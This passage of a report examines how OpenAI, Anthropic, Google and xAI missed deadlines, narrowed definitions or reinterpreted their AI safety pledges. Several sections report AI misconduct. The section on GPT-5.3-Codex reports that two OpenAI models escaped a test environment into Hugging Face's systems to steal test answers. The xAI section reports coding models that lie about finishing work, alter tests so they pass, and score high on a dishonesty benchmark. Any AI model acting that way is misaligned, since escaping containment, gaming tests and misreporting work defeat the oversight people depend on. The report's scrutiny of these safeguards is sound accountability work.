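Adler wrote that "OpenAI is quietly reducing its safety commitments", although he was happy overall that the company had updated the framework. "Quietly" suggests that OpenAI's list of changes did not mention the tests, but Goldman and Kahn do not report whether it did. If the list omitted them, OpenAI made a quiet edit within an announced revision. If the list made clear that the tests were no longer required, OpenAI announced the change, and Adler's complaint is about the decision to drop the requirement.

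Anthropic's promise about ASL-4 is more complicated. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with stricter safeguards than the last. It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3, and committed the company to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". Anthropic would therefore have to decide what the next level of danger looked like before its models got close to it.

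In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, before determining whether the model needed them. Its policy did not define ASL-4 in the way the 2023 text had promised. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about this, a spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision. Under that revision, the levels referred to sets of safeguards, and Anthropic no longer had to define the next one in advance.

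After Obsolete published its article, Anthropic added that its current policy did include capability thresholds for ASL-4. But the 2023 commitment also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests meant to show that a model is getting close to a threshold, and the 2025 policy had no detailed version of them. The pledge had failed whether or not Opus 4 would have triggered it, because Anthropic had already withdrawn the promise by then. Anthropic could perhaps have argued that Opus 4 did not trigger it, since the safeguards were only a precaution and the company had not yet reached ASL-3.

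The main version history on Anthropic's website described the major changes in each revision but did not flag this one. A redline linked from the same page did discuss it. If the redline was there when the change took effect, returning readers could have found the discussion, and this counts as an announced revision, though a badly signposted one. That timing is uncertain because the page had no separate redline for the October 2024 rewrite. If the discussion first appeared with the May 2025 update, the change went unannounced for about seven months.

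Even a late redline is useful, because readers can find what they have lost without having saved the old policy themselves.

### Tidying, legal review and moved text

Companies edit pages all the time for ordinary reasons, so an observer who treats every deletion as a retreat will often be wrong. The usual innocent explanations are that someone tidied the page, lawyers asked for the change, or the promise now appears elsewhere. Outsiders can check all of these to some extent.

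An edit that only tidies a policy should leave the same uses prohibited. Readers can check this by taking something the old text clearly prohibited and seeing whether the new text prohibits it too. For example, OpenAI's old ban on "military and warfare" uses would seem to stop an army from using ChatGPT to process procurement orders, but the new ban on harming people or developing weapons probably would not. The edit therefore weakened the rule, though OpenAI may well have wanted a more readable page.

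Legal review is a weaker excuse for narrowing or withdrawing a pledge than it sounds. Lawyers have good reason to dislike broad promises, since a company can get into trouble for public statements it doesn't live up to. But this only explains why the company changed the pledge, and is no evidence that the original pledge still holds. The excuse is better when the old text had become inaccurate, because correcting a false description does not by itself take anything away from users.

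A case from June 2026 shows how difficult this can be to judge from the text alone. ConductAtlas reports that on 9 June OpenAI removed from its privacy policy the descriptions of settings that let users on its Free and Go plans manage how it used their data to target ads. The policy still allowed OpenAI to personalise those ads. ConductAtlas argues that users lost any documented way to control this, but a comparison of two policies cannot establish whether the settings themselves had gone. If they were still in ChatGPT, users had lost an explanation. If OpenAI had removed them, users had lost the control as well. Anyone with a free account could have checked that day and saved a screenshot. (ConductAtlas offers fuller access to its records through a monitoring service, so it has some interest in making such changes sound important.)

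If a company says it has moved a promise to another document, that document should already have been public when the old text was removed, and it should bind the company at least as firmly. OpenAI had a fairly good explanation in January 2025, when it removed the phrase "politically unbiased by default" from its proposals for American AI policy. According to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI updates policy, removes reference to 'politically unbiased' model* (2025), a spokesperson said the company was streamlining the document and pointed to its Model Spec, which describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave. The Model Spec had been public since May 2024, and a promise about OpenAI's own models fits better there than in proposals for the whole industry. The edit probably did not withdraw any pledge, although a link to the Model Spec would have made that clearer.

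Asking the company whether the old promise still applies is often the quickest way to tell an innocent edit from a withdrawn pledge. Clark said Anthropic's White House commitments still applied, so critics could quote him if the company later broke them. OpenAI's spokesperson would not say whether all military use was still prohibited. It is reasonable to conclude that a company has withdrawn a pledge if it refuses to answer and its new wording allows something the old wording prohibited. A refusal alone doesn't prove this, because press officers avoid many harmless questions.

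## Missed deadlines and late model documentation

When a company fails to keep a promise and doesn't announce it, the text of the promise stays the same, so people can find the failure without old copies of a web page. But someone has to know that the promised act was due and notice that the company did it late or not at all.

How easily outsiders can tell whether a company has missed a deadline depends on what it promised. If it named a date, anyone can check. If it promised to act when something else happened, such as publishing a system card when it released a model, observers have to date both events and agree on what counts as a release. A promised amount of money or computing power is much harder to check. Usually only the company knows how much it has spent and what total a percentage refers to, and there may be no particular day on which a shortfall becomes visible.

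### The Seoul deadline

The *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* set the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025, as the deadline for safety frameworks. The same deadline appears in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, a statement from the end of the Seoul summit. This pledge is easier to check than most AI pledges because each signatory owed one document by one date and the list of signatories was public.

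*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) found that eight of the twenty signatories had failed to honour the commitment. In December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six signatories with no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. METR didn't count what the other two had published: IBM's summary of its existing AI governance practices and Samsung's safety framework for AI that runs on its devices.

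The latest check, by the Future of Life Institute, covers only two of the eight. The institute found that Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) still had no published framework in June 2026. Its November 2025 entry for *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* had listed Z.ai's framework as published, but METR's December list supports the later finding. The institute doesn't grade the other six, so between two and eight companies still lack a framework that METR would count.

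Most companies that missed the summit deadline did not publish a framework afterwards. METR's March 2025 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve companies with frameworks, and its December list had the same twelve. No other signatory had published a first framework in those nine months. This may be because the summit gave companies a reason to publish, and the commitments set no second deadline for those that missed it.

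Counting documents also overstates compliance among the companies that did publish. The Midas Project (2025) checked the sixteen original signatories against each part of the promise shortly after the Paris summit and found that most had fallen short on at least one part, including Meta, which had published a framework, and xAI, which had published a draft.

### xAI's draft and its second deadline

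xAI (2025) put out its draft framework on 10 February, so on a generous view it met the Seoul deadline on the day. But the commitments required thresholds at which risks would become intolerable, and most of the thresholds in xAI's draft read "X%", followed by an example. xAI wrote that it would choose the benchmarks and set the thresholds for malicious use in a later version. It also applied the draft only to future models "not currently in development", which excluded everything it had released or was building. It seems fairer to say that xAI missed the deadline than that it met it.

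xAI then set its own deadline, writing that it planned to release an updated version "within three months", which meant by 10 May 2025. "Plan" is weaker than "will", but xAI had already promised in Seoul to produce a complete framework, so outsiders could reasonably expect it to do so by the new date. Wiggers (2025), in *xAI's promised safety report is MIA*, reported three days after the deadline that it had passed without any acknowledgement on xAI's official channels.

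The final version of xAI's framework (xAI, 2025) is dated 20 August 2025, 102 days after xAI's own deadline and 191 days after the Paris summit opened. Gallagher counts from the summit when she describes the framework as six months late. xAI put the new date at the start of the document and didn't mention the missed deadline there.

The August version sets two limits. xAI would deploy a model only if it answered fewer than one in twenty restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and lied less than half the time on a test of honesty under pressure. xAI soon disputed the scope of the second limit. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* calls the loss of the draft's thresholds the biggest change. That's a little unfair given those two limits, but it is right about the tests of dangerous capability. The draft had example thresholds for six of them, covering subjects such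 as practical virology and hacking, and the final version had none.

Some of xAI's promises also became weaker between its February draft and the version it published in August. In the draft, xAI wrote that if it learned of an imminent threat of serious harm, it "would immediately notify" the relevant law enforcement agencies. In August it wrote that it "may notify" them if it judged this to be warranted. The draft also committed xAI to temporarily shutting a system down if leaving it running made a catastrophe materially and unjustifiably more likely, but in August xAI wrote that it "may" do so. A company that publishes late can therefore keep its promise to produce a document but commit to less in it than the draft led readers to expect.

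xAI has been more punctual when the law set the date. California's Senate Bill 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and xAI (2025) issued a renamed version, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, in the last days of December. A further version from xAI (2026) took effect on 30 June.

### Models released before their system cards

The duty to publish a system card is vaguer than the Seoul deadline. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) quotes what Google's reports under the White House commitments should include, such as safety evaluations, significant limitations and the results of adversarial testing. Google also agreed to a G7 code of conduct in October 2023 and later to the Seoul commitments, both of which call for public reporting on what models can and cannot do. But none of the wording quoted in the article requires a company to publish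 its report on the day of release.

A company that publishes a model card three weeks after release can therefore argue that the card wasn't late. The White House wording weakens that argument, because companies are supposed to publish the results of tests used to judge a model's "fitness for deployment", which are most useful to readers when deployment begins. The companies' past practice also weakens it, since OpenAI, for example, released GPT-5 and several other models with same-day safety reports, which gave its customers reason to expect one.

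#### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, claiming that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". After that claim, Google could hardly argue that the model was below the frontier and therefore not covered by the White House commitments. *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, published by PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, dates the first model card to 16 April, 22 days after release. According to TIME, the card had only a brief section on safety tests, and Google added a 17-page document with specific evaluations on 28 April.

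Google changed its explanation for the delay within a day. On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The next day Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that Google had not published a model card because the release was "experimental". She said such releases were a limited way to collect feedback, and that Google would publish a card when the model went into production.

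Under this explanation, a proper launch still requires a card, so the only question is whether this was a proper launch. Google had rolled the model out to all of its free users a few days earlier, and TIME puts their number in the hundreds of millions, so the release doesn't seem limited. Still, in its first public statement about the delay, Google offered a reading of its duty under which no card was due yet. The late card is therefore better classified as a reinterpretation than as a silent lapse.

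In an open letter that PauseAI released on 29 August, sixty British parliamentarians objected that the experimental label did not "absolve Google of its safety obligations". *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that they asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public could use it, and to commit to a set timeline for its safety reports. Both changes would be useful, though the second request also shows how little the original pledges specified about timing. Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including the Seoul ones.

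The letter also raised a less excusable failure, Google's silence about outside testing. In Seoul, Google had promised to explain how, "if at all", governments and other outsiders took part in assessing its models. The April card didn't mention outside testers until Google revised it on the 28th, and the revision didn't name them. Google also didn't answer Fortune's direct questions about government testing. In late August, 157 days after release, it told TIME that the testers included the UK AI Security Institute and three private organisations, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. It added that the institute had received the model only after its public release. Under the Seoul promise, Google could have said in March that no government had tested the model. It said nothing either way, so this is a silent lapse.

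The head of PauseAI's British branch told TIME that the group picked Google as its target because DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and that it was worried about other companies too. The choice therefore doesn't mean that Google was the worst offender.

#### OpenAI and xAI

OpenAI released deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, in February 2025. TIME reports that the company said it had done "rigorous safety testing" but took 22 days to publish the results. Google's delay was the same, but there was a dispute about whether its release counted.

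In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and announced that it would not publish a safety report for it. The company argued that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", because its reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, did better on many benchmarks. The Seoul commitments apply only to frontier AI, which they define as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". A model that does worse than its maker's other models on many tests may well fall short of that definition, and it would also fall outside the White House commitments. The Seoul definition doesn't specify whether a model has to match the most advanced models at everything or only at some things. If some things are enough, OpenAI might have owed a report, but the missing report probably did not break either pledge.

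xAI's Grok 4 is a clearer case, since xAI presented it as a flagship. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reported on 17 July 2025 that there was still no system card. A card for the model is dated 20 August, the same day as xAI's final framework, but TIME was still reporting on 29 August that xAI had not released a safety report. Either TIME missed the card or xAI put it online after the date printed on it. xAI was not among the companies that made the White House commitments, and its own framework only listed benchmark results among the things it "may publish", so its duty to report came from Seoul.

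| Model | Released | Safety document | Days after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI deep research | Early February 2025 | Late February 2025 | 22 |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | Short card, 16 April 2025 | 22 |
| | | Fuller evaluations, 28 April 2025 | 34 |
| OpenAI GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | OpenAI said it would not publish one | Does not apply |
| xAI Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | Card dated 20 August 2025 | At least 42 |

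The column shows days after release rather than days late, because the pledges set no deadline. SB 53 has since set one for large developers. The known disputes of 2026, such as the one over Google's updated Deep Think mode, have been more about which releases need new documentation than about timing.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work on superalignment, its name for the problem of controlling AI systems much more capable than people. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team. OpenAI said it was dedicating to the problem "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". ("Compute" is the industry's word for computing power, which mostly comes from scarce and expensive chips.)

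Outsiders could not have checked the promise, despite its exact-sounding terms, because OpenAI did not say how much compute it had secured or how it would spread the 20% over the four years. Suppose the total in July 2023 was 100 units. OpenAI then had to provide 20 units for this research by July 2027, whether it delivered five a year or nearly all of them at the end. If its total supply doubled every year, it would have 1,600 units by 2027, and the promised 20 would be just over 1% of that. If the announcement instead meant that a fifth of OpenAI's compute would always go to this research, as a reader might have assumed, the research would receive 320 units in 2027.

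Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. Later that month, Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused its requests for more chips.

This is good evidence that the team was short of compute, but weaker evidence that OpenAI had already broken the promise. Kahn's sources were anonymous, and with more than three of the four years remaining, OpenAI could in theory have made up the difference later through other teams. That became harder to believe after it dissolved the team it created for the purpose. Researchers also can't plan much around a promise that can be postponed until its final year.

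In July 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then to one research problem. In August 2024 Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that the company was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the whole company, and said this was the July 2023 pledge. Altman's version could mean far more compute if the 20% applied to a growing total, but it also let OpenAI count ordinary safety testing of its products. He gave no figures for either version. If Kahn's sources were right, OpenAI had failed to keep the original pledge, without saying so, before Altman reinterpreted it.

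Without the departures in May 2024, the public might never have heard about the shortage. By contrast, a watchdog noticed xAI's missed deadline within days because it only had to look for a document.

### Anthropic's report on itself

Outsiders would also have struggled to catch the late evaluations and unclear record-keeping that Anthropic admitted in October 2024, after reviewing its first year under the Responsible Scaling Policy. It also said that standard techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, might have slightly improved the model's performance in some evaluations.

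The shortfall in testing matters more than the three-day delay, because a test that doesn't draw out a model's full capabilities can make the model look less dangerous than it is. Anthropic judged that both posed minimal risk, and said it had used the three extra days to improve the tests.

In the same announcement, Anthropic changed how many months of improvements to a model after its initial training could trigger a new round of testing, from three to six. It explained that the shorter interval had pushed its staff to put the frequency of tests ahead of their quality. Anthropic had missed a deadline and responded by moving it, but readers could see both the breach and the new interval and judge the explanation for themselves.

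This one case is limited evidence of Anthropic's candour, because a company risks little by admitting to a three-day delay compared with admitting that it skipped a test or released a model it should have held back. Public admissions may therefore be mostly of small breaches, even at a company that is more open than its competitors.

### Whether lateness does any harm

Companies can reasonably argue that a late document is better than none and that a short delay rarely hurts anyone. The strength of this defence depends on what the document was for.

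Lateness is hardest to excuse for safety frameworks. A company is supposed to use a framework to decide what would stop a release before it has a tempting new product. xAI released Grok 4, its flagship model, two months after its self-imposed deadline for the framework and six weeks before the date on the final version. At the time, its only published framework was a draft with most of the thresholds unset. Publishing the final version in August could not change how xAI had decided to release the model.

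The defence of late system cards looks stronger in hindsight. In its evaluations, Google found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had made "significant" but not yet dangerous progress in areas including hacking. The missing report therefore probably did no harm to the people using the model in March, though they had no way of knowing that at the time.

Kevin Bankston, who advises the Center for Democracy and Technology on AI governance, told Fortune that companies unable to meet even these basic commitments are clearly releasing models too quickly. Google said it had finished its tests before the release. If so, only the write-up was late. That is reassuring about the tests but makes the delay harder to explain, because Google could have published a two-page summary on the first day and the details later.

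A strict rule requiring model cards on release day may encourage companies to publish less. Critics faulted Meta's Llama 4 card for being about as brief as Google's first Gemini card. Companies would serve customers better by publishing a short card on release day and a full one within a fixed period than by publishing only a short card or only a late one, provided they committed to both dates in advance.

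Delay also matters for OpenAI's compute pledge, which was meant to get the research done before the company built systems that needed it. Chips that arrive in the fourth year can't help with models trained in the second, even if the total eventually reaches 20%.

Anthropic's three-day delay was probably harmless by the same standard. Regular testing was meant to catch a dangerous capability before the model had improved much further, and three days is a small part of a three-month interval. The delay would be much harder to defend if earlier results had shown the model close to a threshold, or if Anthropic had released it to customers during those three days.

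## Reinterpretation of key terms

Google explained its late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro by calling the release "experimental", and OpenAI said it did not need to publish a report on GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model". Both companies left their pledges unchanged and argued that the wording did not cover these releases. Such an argument is a reinterpretation if it relies on a weaker reading of the pledge than the one the company gave the public.

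Honest companies also have to explain what their words mean, and an explanation can disappoint readers without being a retreat. Four tests help to tell a reinterpretation from an honest clarification:

1. Earlier meaning: what did the company say or imply the term meant before the dispute?
2. Timing: did the new reading appear only when the pledge became costly?
3. Work left: on the new reading, does the pledge still require anything?
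4. Ambiguity: do readers with no stake in the answer find the text unclear?

None of these settles a case alone. Timing is the easiest to misuse, because people often don't notice that a clause is unclear until the first case it might cover, which is usually also the first time the pledge burdens the company. It therefore matters whether the company could have foreseen the case. Evidence of ambiguity is most useful if it predates the dispute, since most people who read the clause closely afterwards have already taken a side.

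Suppose a company promises to test every "major" model and later explains that a model is major only if the company says so. Under that reading, the pledge would not require the company to test anything. Nobody would bother to write such a pledge, so this is very unlikely to be what "major" originally meant.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and long-range autonomy

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, and for the first time treated a model as High in cybersecurity. Under its Preparedness Framework, that rating triggers several safeguards. The dispute is about the ones against misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its makers did not intend. OpenAI set out the requirement in a table with a column for the capability, another for the harm it could lead to, and a third for the safeguards:

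| Capability | Associated risk | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| The model removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations | Attackers could automate and multiply existing attacks. Also, "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", a model that can get past OpenAI's controls could undermine its ability to manage all other risks | Among others, "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment" |

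Long-range autonomy means that a model can carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without a person directing it.

OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it had "recently realized" its wording was ambiguous and could give readers the impression that any model rated High in cybersecurity needed the misalignment safeguards for internal use. OpenAI's "intended meaning" was that a model needs them only if it also has long-range autonomy, and the company had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had that capability.

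Most people who commented on the clause thought it was clear. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* that he read it as unambiguous, and according to Gallagher, Steven Adler did too. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, as saying "it doesn't look ambiguous to me."

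But better evidence supports OpenAI's side. When the framework came out in April 2025, AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* listed misalignment safeguards among the consequences of a High cybersecurity rating, but qualified this with "probably". A note explained that the safeguards might apply only alongside long-range autonomy and concluded, "It's not clear". The post appeared ten months before anyone had a reason to argue about the clause, and it calls OpenAI "very untrustworthy on AI safety", so it was hardly written to excuse the company.

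The text supports both readings. OpenAI can point out that the safeguards exist to control the risk in the neighbouring column, where the condition about autonomy appears. It can also cite its proposed response to long-range autonomy elsewhere in the framework, which is to require a report on misalignment safeguards if the model is also High in any category. That requirement would be redundant for cybersecurity if the High rating alone were enough. Critics can answer that OpenAI wrote other conditions into the safeguards column, such as "large-scale internal deployment", but none about autonomy.

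In practice, the two readings differ mainly over the burden of proof. Even if a High rating alone triggers the safeguards, OpenAI's appendix lets the company meet the standard by using tests of long-range autonomy to show that the model cannot act on its own. On OpenAI's reading, the company can go ahead unless there is evidence that the model can. A company without good tests of autonomy would therefore need the safeguards on the first reading, but could go ahead without them on OpenAI's.

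OpenAI admitted in the system card that it lacked robust evaluations and thresholds for long-range autonomy and had to rely on proxies such as TerminalBench, which measures how well a model completes tasks by typing commands into a computer. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 77.3% on version 2.0 of that benchmark, up from 64% for its predecessor. OpenAI had not published a score that would count as autonomy, so nobody outside the company could tell what result would have triggered the safeguards.

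The other results in the card are mixed. In one test by Irregular, a security lab, GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the multi-stage attack challenges, which supports OpenAI's finding. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model kept making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours, and OpenAI wrote that its own simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy".

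Mowshowitz's best objection is that OpenAI treated its two uncertainties differently. It rated GPT-5.3-Codex High in cybersecurity without definitive evidence, because it could not rule that level out. If it had applied the same rule to autonomy, the model would have needed the misalignment safeguards even on OpenAI's reading. Those safeguards were not fully in place. OpenAI had monitored internal use for five months, but only after the fact, and it conceded that this monitoring would not be "adequate for a Safeguards Report", which is supposed to show that safeguards are sufficient.

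OpenAI's earlier wording does not settle much. In its April 2025 announcement, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI wrote that systems reaching High "must have safeguards that sufficiently minimize the associated risk" before deployment. It mentioned no second condition, but the meaning of "associated risk" depends on the disputed table.

OpenAI does much worse on timing. In the November 2025 system card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier coding model, OpenAI wrote that it expected models to cross the High threshold in cybersecurity "in the near future". It had more than two months to reread the clause and publish a correction. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have done this before the release. Instead, OpenAI published the clarification in the system card for the first model that the stricter reading would have constrained.

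Under OpenAI's reading, the pledge still requires the safeguards for a model with both capabilities. But OpenAI decides when a model has long-range autonomy, and without a threshold it can keep putting off that decision. In July 2026, two later OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026), the Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, argues that a model that reportedly worked independently for days clearly has long-range autonomy, "so where are the safeguards now". The breach is not direct evidence about GPT-5.3-Codex, but it is the kind of situation in which OpenAI's own reading requires the safeguards.

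The pledge may also have been weak before OpenAI reinterpreted it. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) argue, in the words of their title, that *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*. OpenAI's leaders can accept whatever risk remains after the safeguards, regardless of what the company's safety advisers recommend. Even so, OpenAI told the public to expect certain safeguards at a certain level, and people could reasonably rely on that.

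This was probably a reinterpretation, though a closer case than most critics suggested, because the table had always included the condition about autonomy. The stronger complaint is that OpenAI resolved two doubts in its own favour when it released the model, one about the framework's wording and one about the model itself. OpenAI also promised to state its meaning more explicitly in future versions of the framework. In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was still preparing the next version, so the unclear clause remained in place for at least six months after the dispute.

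### The allegation under SB 53

The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken California's SB 53 as well as its own policy. OpenAI told Nolan that it was "confident in our compliance". The attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the law but would not confirm or deny an investigation.

California has since sued OpenAI, but apparently over later events. The state opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face breach in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The attorney general sued in mid-November. The department's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) describes the suit as a response to cybersecurity incidents and alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested advanced models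 without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public. The state also accuses the company of deceptive safety claims, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026).

As of early December, no court or regulator seems to have ruled publicly on the February allegation, and the court hearing the new suit may never decide what the clause meant. The two disputes are closely related, though, because OpenAI wrote the misalignment safeguards for models in use inside the company, and the state's complaint is about models OpenAI was still developing and testing.

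If a court considers GPT-5.3-Codex, the AI Lab Watch post would be among OpenAI's best evidence that its reading was reasonable. The post would help against a charge of misleading the public, because of the law's good-faith exemption, but less against a charge of not following the framework, because the court would have to decide which reading was right.

Mowshowitz, who thinks OpenAI broke the law, also points out an awkward feature of it. California would be punishing OpenAI for having made a good commitment and for being honest about not meeting it. A competitor that had never promised misalignment safeguards would face no such claim. (OpenAI has since asked for a tougher law. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, notes that the company had originally opposed the bill.)

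### Gemini 3 Deep Think

Google's disputed term was a "material increase in performance". According to Gallagher, Google commits in its Frontier Safety Framework to re-evaluating a model when an update brings such an increase or "meaningful new capabilities". On 12 February 2026, Google released an updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode for Gemini 3. The updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract reasoning puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

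When the Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations, a spokesperson answered that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the evaluations of that model applied. This is a possible reading, because running a model in a new way without further training is arguably not an update to it. Gallagher's comparison may also exaggerate the change, since the previous version of Deep Think would presumably have scored higher than plain Gemini 3 Pro.

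Evaluations for dangerous capabilities are supposed to measure what a model can do at its best. A mode that makes Gemini much better at solving puzzles could also make it better at planning a cyberattack, and old evaluations of a weaker configuration can't show whether it does. It's hard to argue that a score 2.7 times as high is not a material increase, even if people can disagree about what counts as an update.

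Google's reading would make the promise largely redundant. If new modes never count, the promise covers only changes to the underlying model, and Google seems to publish a new card for those anyway, as it did a week later for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The timing also looks poor, since Google offered this reading after the launch, in answer to a watchdog, although it presumably knew about the improvement beforehand.

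In its second answer, Google told the Midas Project that it had "conducted additional safety evaluations" and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. If Google ran them before 12 February and they covered the risks in its framework, it did what the quoted clause required. The remaining complaint would be that it published nothing. Mowshowitz also objected to this, writing that the mode arrived with "zero safety discussions whatsoever". But if Google had already run new evaluations, it is odd that it first relied on the old ones, since saying it had tested the model again would have been a much better answer.

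Google's answer is a reinterpretation if Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and the extra evaluations were limited or late. If Deep Think was already running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, as Gallagher suspects, Google instead silently failed to keep its pledge. Google could resolve most of this uncertainty by stating which model served Deep Think users that week and when it ran the additional tests.

### xAI's limit on lying

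In its August 2025 framework, xAI pledged not to deploy a model that lied half the time or more on MASK, a test that compares what a model says under pressure with what it says when asked neutrally. A week later, the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a dishonesty rate of 71.9% on the test. Gallagher reports that xAI justified the release by saying the threshold did not apply because the model was designed for coding.

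A limit designed for general chatbots could be the wrong one for a narrow tool. MASK puts a model in situations where it has a reason to deceive someone, such as speaking for a company with something to hide. Programmers rarely put a coding assistant in such situations, so its MASK score may not predict how it behaves when it edits a file.

But coding models have many opportunities to deceive people. One programmer quoted by Mowshowitz complained that GPT-5.3-Codex, like all other models, "will still lie about finishing work" and change tests to make them pass. Gallagher argues that the risk of losing control is, if anything, greater when a model acts on a computer than when it only talks. xAI's framework used the limit to manage that risk, so the fact that a model is only for coding is a weak reason to waive it.

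The timing is the most damaging part. xAI published the framework a week before releasing Grok Code Fast 1, when it very likely knew, or could easily have found out, how the model scored. It could have exempted coding models in the framework, which would have let critics object before the release. A percentage also leaves little room for interpretation.

xAI's reading did leave the limit some work. The company later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, a general model, with a reported score of 49%. Gallagher calls this an "honesty rate", but she also places it just below the threshold, which makes sense only if 49% is how often the model lied. So the general model passed, by one percentage point. That is a very small margin. On a test with 1,000 questions, chance alone would move a score near 50% by up to about three points in either direction, so a repeat of the test could easily have put Grok 4.1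 Thinking over the limit.

xAI has the weakest case of the three companies. Its pledge set a numerical limit, its model clearly exceeded that limit, and the text as the public understood it contained no exemption.

### Definitions narrowed by amendment

A company can also narrow a term by amending its definition. This is a revision rather than a reinterpretation, because the text changes, but it can have the same effect if the amendment comes just before the term would have applied.

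Anthropic narrowed the meaning of its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025. The standard was supposed to protect model weights from theft, and the policy listed the kinds of thief it did not have to stop. Anthropic says the only insiders it had explicitly excluded until then were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as an employee working for a foreign intelligence service. Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May, also excluded "sophisticated insiders". Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards.

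Anthropic called the revision minor. Whether it was depends on how many employees count as sophisticated insiders, a term that covered people with access to systems that process model weights. Outsiders do not know that number. The change was small if only a few engineers have that access, but if most of the technical staff do, Anthropic had stopped promising to protect the weights from a large part of its own workforce. A standard that does not have to stop an employee may also fail to stop outside criminals, who often break into companies by taking over an employee's account.

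Anthropic's substantive argument was that insider theft of model weights contributes little to the risks that ASL-3 addresses. An amateur trying to make a biological weapon, for example, is unlikely to have an accomplice inside Anthropic. That's plausible, but a thief with other motives might sell or publish the weights, and then the amateur could get them.

The timing raises a worse possibility, that Anthropic was already out of compliance before the amendment took effect. Its policy required ASL-3 security once the company could not rule out that a model needed it. If its defences already met the old standard, it is hard to see why it had to change the standard that month. There are innocent explanations, such as temporary protections that met the old standard but were too expensive to keep, but outsiders cannot check them.

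People need time to object to a weaker standard before a company relies on it, and eight days is not much. Late changes can still be defended, because companies understand a risk better as it gets closer, and some will surely find at the last minute that their standard was too strict.

Version 2.2 was an announced revision by this report's definitions. Anthropic listed it on the policy page, said which exclusion had changed and linked to a redline. It differs from a reinterpretation mainly because Anthropic did not pretend the old wording had always allowed the change. Its timing looks much like that of OpenAI's note about autonomy.

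Version 3.1, from April 2026, is closer to an honest clarification. The previous version, released in February, set a threshold for AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean either doubling the overall rate of progress or doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic chose the overall rate and said so on its policy page, with a redline.

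Anthropic chose the reading that a company would reach later. Doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the pace of progress, as Anthropic notes in the new text, because progress also depends on computing power. Suppose that, with computing power fixed, the pace of progress is proportional to the square root of research productivity. Doubling productivity would then make progress only about 1.4 times as fast, and AI would have to make researchers four times as productive to double the pace.

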